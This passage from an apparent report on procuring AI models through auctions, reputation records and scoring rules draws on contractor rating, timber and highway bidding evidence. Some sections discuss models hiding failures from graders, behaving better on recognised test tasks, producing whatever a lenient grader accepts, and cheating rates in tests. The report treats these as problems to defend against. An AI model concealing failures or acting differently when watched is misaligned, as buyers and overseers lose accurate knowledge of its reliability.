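| Porter and colleagues | Success rate and cost | Whether the task succeeded | Yes |
| EA-RAM | Surplus, based on the chance that the grader accepts the answer | How to build a good grader | Yes, if the grader notices |
| Patra and colleagues | Cost | The distribution of providers' costs | No, but it affects later selection |
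| STAR | Cost per unit of work | Who can do each step, the workload and the distribution of costs | No |

Honest providers can still misjudge their own performance. *MarketBench* (2026) asked AI models to predict their success and token use on 93 software problems, then calculated bids from their answers, with a $2 penalty for failure. The models greatly underestimated the tokens they would need. Giving them a short record of their own past results made their forecasts more useful.

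Such mistakes can be expensive. If A believed that it succeeded 99% of the time, it would expect to break even at about 4 cents a task in *MarketBench*'s auction. At that price it would actually lose about 14 cents. Such losses might lead providers to measure their models properly, but could also ruin some of them first.

### Liability caps and deposits

To pay for serious harms, C's provider would have to risk $5,000 on a task that earns it an average of 49 cents. Some current contracts rule out most charges of that size. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover customers whose software calls its models through an API key. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, quotes a clause that limits each side's liability, with some exceptions, to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The clause also excludes indirect losses, including lost profits and data. ConductAtlas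 quotes a similar cap from Cohere, another AI company.

A liability cap based on fees gives the most protection to providers of cheap, unsafe models. Over a million tasks in a year, A's customers would pay $20,000 and suffer $10 million in serious harms, so A's provider would cover at most 0.2% of the damage. C's customers would pay $400,000 and suffer $250,000 in harms, which is within the cap. But even with C, a small customer that paid $400 for 1,000 tasks could recover at most $400 of a $5,000 loss.

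Even without a cap, a provider with no money could avoid paying. If A claimed that it never causes serious harm, it would beat C in Porter's auction and earn 49 cents a task until the harm appeared, which takes 500 tasks on average. A would have made about $245 by then and would owe $5,000 it couldn't pay.

A deposit can prevent this. If harms are discovered immediately, A would expect to lose money on the scheme once the deposit exceeded $245. But if nobody noticed for 100,000 tasks, A would earn $49,000 first, so the deposit would have to be at least that large. By then A would have caused about $1 million in harm, so a deposit just large enough to deter A would not fully compensate its customers. The buyer could also delay payment until there has been time to discover harms. This would reduce the deposit needed, but the provider would have to cover its running costs in the meantime.

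Chen, Xin and colleagues suggest that each EA-RAM provider keep a reserve to cover negative payments. The amount needed depends heavily on the kind of failure. If B's provider left its profits in the account, about $20 would cover its ordinary failures more than 99% of the time. C's provider would need about $15,000 to cover its serious harms as reliably. A large developer could easily set that aside, but a provider with 1,000 tasks would collect less than $1,200 in total.

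Porter and colleagues, who worried that large losses might lead to lawsuits, offer a gentler rule for buyers that can verify costs. The buyer pays the provider's actual cost plus a small share of the surplus the task produced. With a share of 1%, a $5,000 harm would cost C's provider $50. The rule's weakness is that it relies on the buyer's cost check, because a provider that secretly ran A and billed for C would save 38 cents a task and lose only about 10 cents in bonuses.

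### Hidden failures and unreliable graders

As with legal liability, a provider pays only for harms that are discovered. If fewer than about 35% of $5,000 harms are discovered, B gets the work instead of C. The buyer could raise the charge to make up for undiscovered harms, for example to $15,000 if it discovers a third of them. But larger charges require larger deposits and are more likely to exceed a liability cap.

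Paying by results can also make dishonest models more profitable. Each time B hides an ordinary failure from the buyer, its provider receives 18 cents instead of paying $1.82. The buyer can counter this by charging the provider less for failures that the model reports. If a reported failure costs the provider $1 and a hidden one costs $40 when discovered, reporting is cheaper as long as the buyer discovers more than one in 40 hidden failures.

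A lenient grader can change which model wins. Suppose EA-RAM's grader accepts every correct answer and half of the failures. A's acceptance rate is then 96% and B's is 98.5%, which gives A a surplus of $1.90 and B a surplus of $1.87. A wins, although B is the better choice, and the buyer ends up 3 cents a task worse off than with a perfect grader. Providers would also have a reason to train their models to produce whatever the grader accepts.

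If the grader sometimes rejects good work, honest providers pay penalties they don't deserve. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) identifies this problem and shows that buyers can't solve it by applying a proper scoring rule to only some of the providers. Shen and colleagues instead limit how much a provider can lose on any one check, by default to 12% of the price. This protects honest providers from bad luck but also limits the penalty for a large lie.

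An independent auditor can make the checks harder to game. A model that can recognize test tasks can behave better on them. Suppose a model normally fails 3% of tasks, but recognizes four in five test tasks and avoids three quarters of its usual failures on those. Its measured failure rate would be only 1.2%.

deVadoss proposes choosing a random sample of real tasks before they arrive and locking in the choice with a cryptographic commitment, which nobody can read or change until the auditor reveals it. The model then can't know which tasks count. This works only if the auditor can judge the results afterward and the company that runs the model has no control over those judgments.

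### Small providers and insurance

The auction theory assumes that providers care only about average profit. Chen, Xin and colleagues defend this assumption for platforms with many requests, where a single failure matters little, but it is less realistic for small firms. If C's provider handled 10,000 tasks, it would have about a 9% chance of losing money, because two serious harms would wipe out its profit. With a million tasks, it would expect to cause 50 serious harms and would have to cause about 150 to lose money. A small provider would probably charge more to cover the risk, and could lose to a larger rival with an equally safe model. Handling more tasks offers less protection against a faulty update that causes many harms at once.

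Insurance can narrow this gap. For C, the premium would be the average loss of 25 cents a task plus a margin for the insurer. The premium has to depend on each model's own harm rate, because otherwise a provider that made its model safer would save nothing. The insurer therefore needs the same evidence as a buyer, but it can spread the cost of testing across its customers. The $8,000 test of C is too expensive for a single buyer with 10,000 tasks, but it would cost 100 such customers only $80 each.

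The provider's liability insurance won't help a customer much if the contract limits what the provider owes. An insurer that covers only that amount would pay the customer with 1,000 tasks at most $400. The customer would have to negotiate a higher cap or buy its own insurance. If the insurer charged the average loss plus 10%, the premium would be about $1.10 a task for B and 28 cents for C. A router could add those premiums to the models' prices and choose C, even if the buyer had never measured either model's harm rate.

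## Choosing by past performance

An insurer would most naturally base its premium on a model's past performance. A buyer can use the same evidence directly, by scoring suppliers on their record instead of their claims. A supplier that does bad work then loses future business, without the buyer needing a deposit or a lawsuit. Acea, the utility that supplies electricity and water to the Rome area, had penalties for bad work in its maintenance contracts but never enforced them, because the Italian courts were too inefficient. In 2007, after some fatal accidents on its work sites, it began to rate its contractors. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) followed the results for ten years.

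### How Acea rated its contractors

The contractors maintained and upgraded Acea's power grid, for example by replacing transformers and underground cables. Acea's engineers used to write a memo after each inspection. From October 2007 they worked through a fixed list of 136 parameters on a tablet, marking each as pass, fail or impossible to inspect. The list covered materials, machinery, site safety and the legal status of the workers. The engineers could score about 34 parameters on a typical visit. To limit corruption, Acea drew both the sites and the three-person audit teams at random.

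A contractor's rating was the weighted share of checks it had passed in the previous 12 months, with weights from 2 to 10. Acea planned to award contracts to the bidder with the highest score:

*score = 0.75 × (1 − price / reserve price) + 0.25 × rating*

The reserve price is a maximum that Acea published in advance, so a decoy bid can't change anyone else's price points. Under this formula, a contractor that passes 90% of its checks can charge more than one that passes 60%, by up to 10% of the reserve price, and still win.

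Acea began the new audits without telling the contractors what they were for. It announced the plan two months later, on 20 December 2007, and held four more meetings over the next 13 months. It told each firm its own rating and showed everyone how the ratings were distributed. Acea still awarded every contract on price alone until mid-2010, but the contractors were already building their records.

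Before the announcement they passed about 25% of checks. By the first auction that used the ratings they passed more than 80%, and the figure then settled at about 90% until the data end in 2017. These are four of the twelve categories:

| Share of checks passed | Before the announcement | After it, price-only auctions | Auctions using ratings | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site safety | 31% | 75% | 92% | 96% |
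| Site regularity | 10% | 61% | 84% | 94% |
| Execution of the work | 19% | 84% | 97% | 98% |
| Equipment and machinery | 70% | 93% | 96% | 95% |

The contractors were clearly responding to the formula. Before the announcement they were most likely to fail the parameters with the highest weights, but afterward they were most likely to pass them. Acea's customers also got better service, which suggests the contractors weren't neglecting work that the formula left out. Time lost to long blackouts fell by about 43 minutes a year per customer, relative to other Italian utilities. Acea's water business, which didn't use the ratings, showed no such improvement in leaks.

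### Why better work cost Acea so little

A contractor could earn a rating only on sites where it was working, so firms cut their prices to win contracts. In the year or so after the announcement, winning discounts rose by 6 to 7 percentage points relative to those at other utilities. Prices then rebounded. Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini (2016), an earlier version of the paper, reported higher prices once suppliers had established a good reputation. In the 2023 estimates, which control for the type of auction, prices in that phase were close to where they started. Prices fell again when Acea began to use the ratings.

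Standard auction theory predicts that the buyer will pay for better quality. If firms differ only in their costs, the same firm wins with or without ratings, and its profit on the contract rises enough to cover its investment in quality. Andreyanov and colleagues argue that Acea's contractors also differed in how easily they could do good work. In a price-only auction, a low-cost but careless firm faces little competition from careful rivals with higher costs, so it can bid well above its own cost. Ratings make those rivals more competitive, which forces the careless firm to bid lower.

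The researchers estimated the size of this effect from 34 of the auctions that used ratings. The winner's costs were 71.6% of the reserve price, up from 71.1% in price-only auctions, because the cheapest firm won less often. The winner's profit fell from 1.8% to 1.6%. The net price increase of about 0.2 points was too small to distinguish from zero.

The contractors had paid for the improvements and were now earning less, and they objected strongly. People at Acea also disagreed about whether the law allowed the company to score a supplier's history instead of its bid. In 2011, after about a year, Acea went back to price-only auctions but let inspectors suspend work if they found major problems.

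Compliance stayed high after that, but it is hard to tell how much the scoring itself contributed, because the audits, the threat of suspension and the investments firms had already made could all have kept standards up. The 25% starting figure comes from only about two months of audits. Acea was also the largest buyer in its market, so its contractors had more reason to please it than a model developer has to please one customer among thousands. The researchers didn't show that fatal accidents fell. They estimated that the safety gains were worth €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year using a rule of thumb that equates 200,000 to 300,000 small lapses with one death.

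### What carries over to AI models

In another draft, Andreyanov and colleagues say that the system suits only buyers who hold many repeated auctions for similar contracts. Many AI buyers easily meet that condition. A buyer with a million similar tasks a year can keep logs and audit any task afterward, whereas Acea carried out 8,974 audits in ten years.

The most useful thing to copy from Acea is probably its choice of what to audit. Deaths were too rare to use for rating contractors (local newspapers had reported only four in 15 years), so Acea checked precautions such as helmets and warning signs. An AI buyer could check whether an agent asked before deleting files, stayed within its permissions and tested its work before reporting success. Suppose that, of the three invented models, B skips a required confirmation in 5% of deletions and C in 1%. An audit of 1,000 deletions by each would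 find about 50 lapses by B and 10 by C, while 1,000 ordinary tasks would probably reveal no serious harm from either. Developers may fix the audited behaviors without making the model safer, so the buyer should also track an outcome outside the audit, as the researchers did with blackouts.

Acea's weights would not work for AI models. Its contractors offered fairly similar prices, so a 25% weight on ratings could change who won. But if the maximum price is 50 cents, model A scores 0.72 even with a rating of zero, while model C scores only 0.40 with a perfect rating. When one model costs 20 times as much as another, the buyer needs to give past performance a much heavier weight or set a minimum rating that excludes A before scoring.

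A contractor's record also stays relevant for longer than a model's. Developers replace models every few months, and a provider can change one without notice. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) describes a router that deals with this by gradually giving old results less weight. In one setting, a result from 333 requests ago counts for 37% of a new one, and a result from 1,000 requests ago for 5%. This lets the router quickly detect when a model gets worse at ordinary work. But all its past results together then count for only about 333 new ones, and even A has about a 50% chance of handling that many requests without causing a serious harm. A buyer should therefore keep a separate, much longer record of harms.

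### Whether to rate the version, the developer or the host

A selector that keeps a long record of harms has to decide how to treat that record when the model changes. A version's own results are the best evidence about it, but a new version has none on the day of its release. If each version's record ends when the version is retired, a developer also loses little by neglecting a model it is about to retire.

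A developer's track record lasts longer than a single model's and gives the developer more to lose. However, it is a poor guide to how any one model will behave. In Gray Swan's tests, the cheating rates of Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%.

The buyer can start by judging each new version on its developer's record, then gradually give more weight to the version's own results. Suppose a developer's earlier models caused one serious harm per 5,000 tasks, and the buyer counts this history as 10,000 tasks with two harms. If the new version then causes one harm in 20,000 tasks, its estimated rate is three in 30,000, or one in 10,000. Its own results alone would give one in 20,000. Giving more weight to history protects the buyer against a lucky start, but it also delays the reward for a real improvement.

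An automated selector should keep a separate record for each provider that hosts someone else's model, covering outages and whether the provider serves the version it names. Otherwise, if a host runs a cut-down copy, the poor results could count against the developer instead of the host.

Records also need to distinguish between kinds of work. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, 2026) notes that competence in one kind of task doesn't reliably transfer to another, and that checks range from quick automated tests to expert review. It proposes a separate "reputation card" for each context that also records how strictly the results were checked. This would stop an agent from being chosen for a security audit because it had completed a thousand easy bug fixes. But a buyer that splits its records among ten kinds of task has, on average, a tenth as much evidence for each.

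### Shedding a bad record

A supplier can escape a bad record by changing its name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this in a game where strangers meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. When names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated last time, so cooperating is in everyone's interest. But if players can change names freely, a player can cheat, gain 2 and come back as a newcomer.

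The players can prevent this by treating newcomers badly until they have earned better treatment, so that anyone who starts again is worse off. This is wasteful, because most newcomers may be honest. But Friedman and Resnick prove that if players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation. An entry fee would let the others trust newcomers immediately, but it would keep out honest people who expect to gain little. Friedman and Resnick also propose giving each person a single permanent identifier per market that doesn't reveal who they are.

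For AI models, a marketplace could tie each identifier to a registered company and its owners. Large developers would find it hard to abandon their names because they depend on them, but a small host or the owner of an anonymous agent can abandon a name much more easily.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) shows that a good reputation can make cheating more attractive, because it brings in more business to exploit. In the paper's main numerical example, an agent handles customers' money for a 6% fee, or can take 70% of it and start again under a new name. If the agent values next period's income at 90% of this period's, a steady dollar of business per period is worth 0.06 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 cents if it stays honest, while cheating yields 70 cents. Every extra dollar of business therefore adds to the temptation, at least when reputations change slowly. A more patient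 agent that values next period's income at 95% would get $1.20 from honesty, so a better reputation would make it less likely to cheat.

A deposit can change the result for the impatient agent. If the agent loses a deposit worth 20% of the business it handles when it cheats, its gain from cheating falls to 50 cents. That is less than it would earn honestly, provided that tying up the deposit costs little. In simulations, Gatta and colleagues also found that cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations when the agent had to start again from nothing than when it kept part of its history. A platform that catches an agent cheating should therefore cancel the agent's accumulated record instead of adding one bad mark to it.

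### Newcomers and trial traffic

A buyer that gives newcomers a score of zero leaves sellers no reason to shed a bad record by re-entering under a new name, but it also shuts out good new models. Acea instead gave any firm with fewer than seven audits in the previous year the average rating of the bidders in that auction. Under this rule, any firm with a below-average rating gains by re-entering as a newcomer. If the average is 88, a firm rated 60 gains an advantage worth about 9% of the reserve price. This danger may be small among construction firms, but it is serious where a seller can create a new listing in minutes.

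Butler, Carbone and colleagues (2020), in *Past Performance and Entry in Procurement*, tested different starting scores in a laboratory. Two established sellers competed in three auctions, and a third seller with lower costs could join the last one. Good quality cost the established sellers €2.00 to provide, and poor quality cost them €1.50. An established seller that delivered good quality received twice its bid if it won the next auction. The newcomer received one, one and a half or two times its bid, depending on the version of the game.

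Compared with a game without ratings, the lowest starting score raised quality but discouraged the newcomer from entering. With a more generous starting score, both quality and entry could rise, and the buyer paid only moderately more or no more. The experiment supports giving newcomers some credit, but sellers in it could not ruin a record and return under another name.

Another approach is to give each new model a small share of the work and see how it does. ParetoBandit briefly forces some requests to go to a new model, then considers it alongside the others as usual. In tests, it took about 142 requests to learn where the new model was worth using. That many requests are enough to judge ordinary quality but far too few to judge safety.

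A longer trial puts more people at risk. Suppose a buyer that normally uses B sends 10,000 of its million tasks to a newcomer that turns out to be as dangerous as A. The buyer should expect 20 serious harms instead of 2. At $5,000 each, the extra 18 would cost $90,000. Restricting the trial to tasks where a serious harm costs $500 would reduce that to $9,000, but the buyer would learn less, since a model that handles receipts safely may not be safe with refunds.

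Trials give providers another reason to change names, because each new name earns another batch of work. If a trial consists of 1,000 tasks at 10 cents each, a buyer could charge a $100 entry fee to remove any profit from joining only for the trial. A good newcomer could earn the fee back later, though a small firm may not be able to pay it to every buyer. A buyer could also cap the total traffic it gives newcomers, but then a provider with many names could crowd out honest newcomers.

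### Shared records for models and agents

Small buyers would gain most from sharing records, since few of them will see enough serious harms on their own to compare models. The records need to include how many tasks each model handled, because a popular model can have more incidents than an obscure one even when it is safer. If A handles 10,000 tasks and C handles a million, A will cause about 20 serious harms and C about 50, although C's rate is 40 times lower. Public collections of user complaints can reveal new kinds of failure, but buyers can't calculate failure rates from them without task counts.

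ERC-8004, the largest experiment so far with open reputation records for AI agents, shows how badly such records can fail. It is a standard for listing and rating agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls, and it went live in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined its records on three blockchains up to 13 May, covering more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 pieces of feedback.

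| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid registration file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing the fakes | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can rate it from another account. Reviewers don't have to prove that they paid for a service. The ratings also measure different things, such as uptime and success rate, so an average of them means little. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that a single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a typical trust threshold of 90 out of 100.

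*Anduin* (2026) describes a system that rates providers using payments instead of reviews. It finds other buyers who have paid the same providers as a given buyer, then uses their other purchases to rate providers that are new to that buyer. One payment is enough to get recommendations. A new provider has no rating until one of these similar buyers tries it, and if several agents share a wallet, the system mixes their histories together. Payments are harder to fake than reviews, but they show only that customers bought the service, not that it was safe.

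*AgentValve* instead limits how much a buyer can lose by trusting the wrong agent. The paper warns that basing payments on a global reputation score could put any amount of a buyer's money at risk. In its system, agents set limits on how much they will trust one another with. An attacker can create a thousand fake agents that vouch for each other, but this doesn't raise the limit that honest agents have set for the group.

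## How bidders exploit scoring formulas

Sellers can exploit a scoring formula without fake reviews or other false claims, by tailoring their offers to it. Road builders and loggers have done this for decades, and economists can measure the effect because governments record both the bids and the final payments.

When a highway department orders a repair, its engineers estimate how much of each material the job will need. Contractors bid a unit price for each material, and the lowest total at the estimated quantities wins. The department then pays for the quantities the job actually uses. Massachusetts and 40 other states buy roadwork this way, according to Bolotnyy and Vasserman's policy brief *Scaling Auctions as Insurance*.

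Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2007), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, give the example of a contractor who reads the plans and concludes that the engineers have allowed for too little asphalt and too much sidewalk:

| | Official estimate | Contractor's forecast | Ordinary bid | Skewed bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt (tons) | 25,000 | 30,000 | $25.00 | $26.60 |
| Sidewalk (square yards) | 10,000 | 7,000 | $9.00 | $5.00 |
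| Rumble strips | 50 | 50 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Total used to pick the winner | | | $715,250 | $715,250 |
| Payment the contractor expects | | | $813,250 | $833,250 |

Both bids have the same chance of winning, but the second brings in $20,000 more. It uses skewed bidding, in which the contractor raises the prices of items the job will use more of than estimated and lowers the prices of items it will use less of. Adding a dollar per ton to the asphalt price adds $25,000 to the bid and $30,000 to the expected payment. Taking a dollar off the sidewalk price cuts the bid by $10,000 but the expected payment by only $7,000. *Optimal Scaling Auctions* (Hernández-Chanto and Rivera Mora, 2024) describes the weights in such a score as prices. A bidder shifts its revenue toward the items where each dollar of revenue adds least to the scored bid.

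### Skewing in timber auctions

The US Forest Service used the same method to sell timber. Its staff surveyed a tract and published the estimated volume of each species. Firms bid a price per unit for each species, and the bid with the highest total at the estimated volumes won. The winner then paid its bid prices for the volume it actually removed. Because the bidders were buying, they gained by offering less for any species that the Forest Service had underestimated.

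Suppose the official estimate is half Douglas fir and half hemlock, but a firm's own survey suggests 60% fir. If the firm bids $100 for each species, its bid averages $100 on the official figures. The average is the same if it bids $50 for fir and $150 for hemlock, but the firm expects to pay an average of $100 under the first bid and $90 under the second.

Athey and Levin (2001), in *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions*, compared bids with later harvests in 697 auctions of tracts with two main species, held in Oregon and Washington between 1976 and 1990. The winner skewed its bid in the profitable direction in 58% of them. That is only modestly better than chance, but many of the official estimates of each species' share were nearly right and left little to exploit. The results for larger errors show that bidders knew something about the errors and used it.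 Where the estimated share of a species was off by at least 2.5 percentage points, 233 winners skewed substantially in the profitable direction and 138 in the wrong one. Where the estimate was more accurate, the split was 87 to 82.

The bidders kept little of the gain. When the estimate was off by another five points, the gap between what the winner bid and what it paid grew by about $4 per thousand board feet of timber. But the winning bid also rose by about $3.20, so the Forest Service was about 76 cents worse off, a loss too small to distinguish from zero. Several firms had usually spotted the error, and each could afford to bid more because of it. If only one firm had spotted it, that firm would have kept the gain.

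Some costs remained despite competition. In 17% of the auctions, a losing bid would have brought in more money at the quantities actually cut. The shortfall came to about 1.7% of total revenue, although firms would have bid differently under a different rule. Firms also paid for their own surveys, typically about $3,800 per tract. They used these partly to find the government's mistakes and partly for other purposes, such as finding insect damage.

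### What keeps bidders from skewing further

A bidder that was certain of the quantities and didn't mind risk would put its whole price on the items with the largest overruns and bid zero for the rest. Collin's *Adaption Costs in Public Procurement Auctions* works this out for a bid of about $832,000 on a California road contract. With perfect foresight, the contractor could have raised its payment for the listed items by 56% without changing the total that decided the auction.

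In practice, contractors bid only slightly more for items that later overrun. In 414 California paving contracts from 1999 and 2000, Bajari and colleagues found that when an item overran by 10%, contractors had bid only about a quarter of a percent more for it. Collin repeated the calculation on data up to 2005 and found an increase of about half a percent, and slightly less among winning bidders.

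The rules may be part of the reason. California can reject a bid with lopsided prices, and it can renegotiate the price of any item that overruns by more than 25%. It passed over the lowest bidder in about 4% of contracts, and people in the industry told Bajari and colleagues that unbalanced prices were the most likely reason. In 1993, the Forest Service capped bids on individual species. For instance, a firm whose overall bid was 1.5 times the overall minimum price could bid at most three times the minimum for any one species. Staff also watched the logging more closely when a bid was heavily skewed.

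Risk seems to matter even without such rules. In the example with fir and hemlock, the skewed bid saves $10 if the tract is 60% fir, but costs $10 extra if it is 40% fir. The full version of *Scaling Auctions as Insurance*, by Bolotnyy and Vasserman (2019), examines bridge maintenance in Massachusetts, where near-zero prices were rare although the state didn't penalize them. Firms bid more for items they expected to overrun, and less for items whose quantities were hard to predict. A cautious firm would bid this way because it doesn't want its income to depend on a quantity it can't forecast. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2023), which puts the sample at 440 projects, suggests that states could lower their costs by making projects more predictable.

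Inaccurate estimates also raise costs even when bidders don't skew their bids. Contractors bid higher to cover the expense of reorganizing crews and negotiating extra payments when plans change partway through a job. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) estimate these costs at 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid, far more than California lost to skewed bidding.

### When scoring helped the buyer

The highway rule that adds a charge for each day of roadwork to the price has a much better record. Lewis and Bajari (2011) studied it in California in *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives*. Their working paper (Bajari and Lewis, 2009) covers more than 1,300 contracts from 2003 to 2008, some awarded on price plus time and others on price alone.

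Under the time-based rule, contractors promised to finish in about 60% of the days that the state's engineers had allowed, and they almost always kept the promise. The time saved was worth an average of $6.4 million per contract to commuters, while the winning bid was $1.5 million higher than on similar contracts awarded on price alone. The $6.4 million depends on estimates of traffic delays and the value of drivers' time, but it would have to be more than four times too high for the increase in price to exceed the benefit.

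A contractor gained nothing by promising to finish sooner than it could, because the state charged for late days at the same rate it used in the score. Suppose the rate is $10,000 a day, and a contractor that needs 100 days promises 80. It can raise its price by $200,000 without changing its score, but it pays $200,000 for finishing 20 days late. If the late charge were $4,000 a day, the contractor would pay $80,000 and keep $120,000. The state could also demand a convincing timetable from a winner whose promise looked unrealistic.

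A buyer of AI models can copy this for response time or outages. If the score credits a provider with a tenth of a cent for each second it promises to save, the contract should take back a tenth of a cent for each promised second it fails to save. Promises about rare, serious harms are much harder to enforce this way, for the same reasons that it is hard to charge providers for those harms.

The highway results also bear on how large the weight should be. Contractors could save a few days cheaply, but saving many days was very expensive. Bajari and Lewis estimated that the ideal policy would gain commuters about $1.5 billion more than it cost contractors. A policy with weaker incentives would have gained $1.2 billion, with no more spent on speeding up the work than under the existing policy, which used strong incentives on a minority of contracts. The published paper lowers the estimate for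 the ideal policy to $1.14 billion, or from 29% of the contracts' value to 22%.

### Bidding errors in the laboratory

Albano, Cipollone and colleagues (2018), in *Scoring Rules in Experimental Procurement*, tested how bidders without contractors' years of practice cope with scoring formulas. They put 90 students into groups of five and had each group compete in 11 auctions. In each auction, the computer gave every student a quality level, and the student chose only how large a discount to offer. Higher quality cost more to supply. The score was a weighted average of quality and discount, with two thirds of the weight on quality for some groups and on the discount for the others.

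The most efficient bidder, defined as the one that could reach the highest score without losing money, won 95% of the auctions when quality had the larger weight but only 43% when the discount did. Yet the students' bids were closer to the theoretical recommendation when the discount had the larger weight, probably because a badly chosen discount lost them more points under that formula.

The explanation is how close the competitors' best possible scores were. Under the formula that favored quality, these scores ranged from 0.25 for the lowest quality to 0.67 for the highest. Under the other formula, eight of the 11 quality levels had best possible scores between 0.49 and 0.56, so a small bidding error could change the winner.

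This shows that a formula can give different offers nearly equal scores, so that mistakes decide the result. A router's operator can check for this by recording how often the winner leads by less than the likely error in its predicted quality. The experiment doesn't show that a heavy weight on quality is better for buyers, because each formula defines the most efficient bidder differently. It also can't show how bidders inflate quality, since the students had no control over it. The students saw no results until the end, so they had no chance to learn, whereas a firm that sells to a router all day can change its price and watch what happens to its traffic.

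### Token prices

AI providers usually charge one price for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher one for output tokens, which it writes. A ranking that shows a single price has to assume a mix of the two, just as a highway engineer has to assume a quantity of asphalt. Suppose it assumes three input tokens for every output token. A provider that charges $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens then ties with one that charges $1 and $9, at an average of $3. The tie holds only for that mix:

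| Input tokens per output token | Average price at $2 and $6 | Average price at $1 and $9 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | $2.40 | $1.80 |
| 3 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 1 | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| ⅓ | $5.00 | $7.00 |

A buyer whose agents write as much as they read would pay 25% more with the second provider, although the ranking treats the two as equal. A provider that expected such customers could lower its input price, raise its output price and earn more from them without falling in the ranking. This is an inference from the evidence on roads and timber. Different prices can also reflect different costs.

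As in the timber auctions, skewing the price is risky. If the ranking sends the second provider customers with long documents and short answers, it will earn less than its rival would. But a provider can manage this risk better than a logger can, because it can see from its own traffic what mix its customers use, and its model determines how long the answers are.

The simplest defense is for the buyer to replace the assumed mix with its own. It can run a sample of its tasks through each model, count the tokens each one uses, since some produce far more than others, and multiply them by that model's prices. A buyer with no usage history could compare prices at several plausible mixes and prefer a provider that is reasonably cheap at all of them. Limiting the ratio between the two prices, as the Forest Service did with its cap, would also prevent extreme skewing, but it would exclude providers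 whose costs actually differ that much.

Asking for one fixed price per task would remove the need for an assumed mix. The provider would bear the risk of unusually long tasks and would charge for it. About half the timber firms in a survey that Athey and Levin cite named risk as the main drawback of fixed-sum sales, and several said they bid less because of it. A fixed price would also give the provider a reason to cut answers short, so it suits work whose results the buyer can check.

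### Effort that moves to what is measured

Skewing changes only the price, but a formula can also change the product by drawing a supplier's effort toward whatever the buyer measures. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) set out the theory in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. If an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks and raises the reward for those, the worker gives up more reward by spending time on the others. In one of their examples, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking.

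Suppose a developer has ten safety engineers, and a public test covers half the harm its model causes. In both the tested and untested areas, *n* engineers prevent 20*n* − *n*² harms a year, so each additional engineer prevents fewer than the one before. With five engineers in each area, they prevent 75 harms of each kind, or 150 in total. If buyers start to reward the test score heavily and the developer moves all ten engineers to the tested area, they prevent 100 harms there and none elsewhere. The measured result improves by a third, even though the total number of harms prevented falls from 150 to 100.

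Nobody has cheated in this example, and a stricter check of the test would show that the improvement is real. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that when an important task is hard to measure, the buyer may do better to weaken the reward for the measured task, or sometimes to remove it. The buyer can instead measure more, as California's engineers do with random checks on materials and workmanship, so that a contractor can't easily save days by building a worse road.

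Qualities that the buyer doesn't score sometimes improve along with those it does. Acea's customers, for example, lost less time to blackouts even though Acea's contractor ratings didn't cover blackouts. Similarly, work on one kind of safety can help with another. An agent that learns to ask before deleting files may also ask before sending them.

Averages over several tests create a related problem, because their weights may not match the buyer's mix of work. Suppose a safety score gives equal weight to reading web pages and managing files. One model causes harm on 1% of web tasks and 5% of file tasks, and another on 3% of each, so both average 3%. For a buyer whose work is 90% file management and 10% web reading, the first model causes harm on 4.6% of tasks and the second on 3%.

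### How much to trust a score that suppliers can inflate

Gaming, which raises a score without improving what the buyer receives, calls for a different adjustment. If every supplier inflated its score by the same amount, the buyer could subtract that amount and lose no information. But some suppliers can inflate their scores more easily than others, and the buyer can't tell a safe model from one whose developer is good at tests. Frankel and Kartik (2022) study this problem in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. A higher weight on a score gives suppliers more reason to inflate it, which makes it less informative.

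In a simple version of their model, the buyer's estimate of a supplier's quality is the measured score times a weight *w*. A supplier gains *w* for each point it adds to its score, but each further point is harder to fake than the last. If adding *e* points costs it *e*²/2*k*, where *k* is its private ease of gaming, it does best by adding *wk* points. The buyer subtracts the average inflation, and what remains is:

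*measured score = true quality + w × ease of gaming*

Here both terms are differences from the average. Suppose that they are unrelated and that each has a variance of 1. The buyer's estimate is *w* times the measured score, so its average squared error is:

*(1 − w)² + w⁴*

The first part is the cost of paying too little attention to real differences in quality. The second is the cost of mistaking gaming for quality. Without gaming, the second part would vanish and the best weight would be 1. With gaming, the results are:

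| How the buyer sets the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Commits to a weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Adjusts to the gaming it sees | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Takes the score at face value | 1 | 1.00 |

Taking the score at face value is no better than ignoring it, because suppliers then inflate it so much that its errors are as large as the buyer's uncertainty without it.

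A buyer that adjusts sets the most accurate weight for the gaming it observes. If the current weight is *w*, the new one is 1/(1 + *w*²). Suppliers respond to the new weight, and the buyer adjusts again. The only weight at which neither side would change is 0.68, the solution of *w*³ + *w* = 1. A buyer that commits in advance also accounts for the gaming its weight will cause. It minimizes the total error by solving 2*w*³ + *w* = 1, which gives a weight of 0.59.

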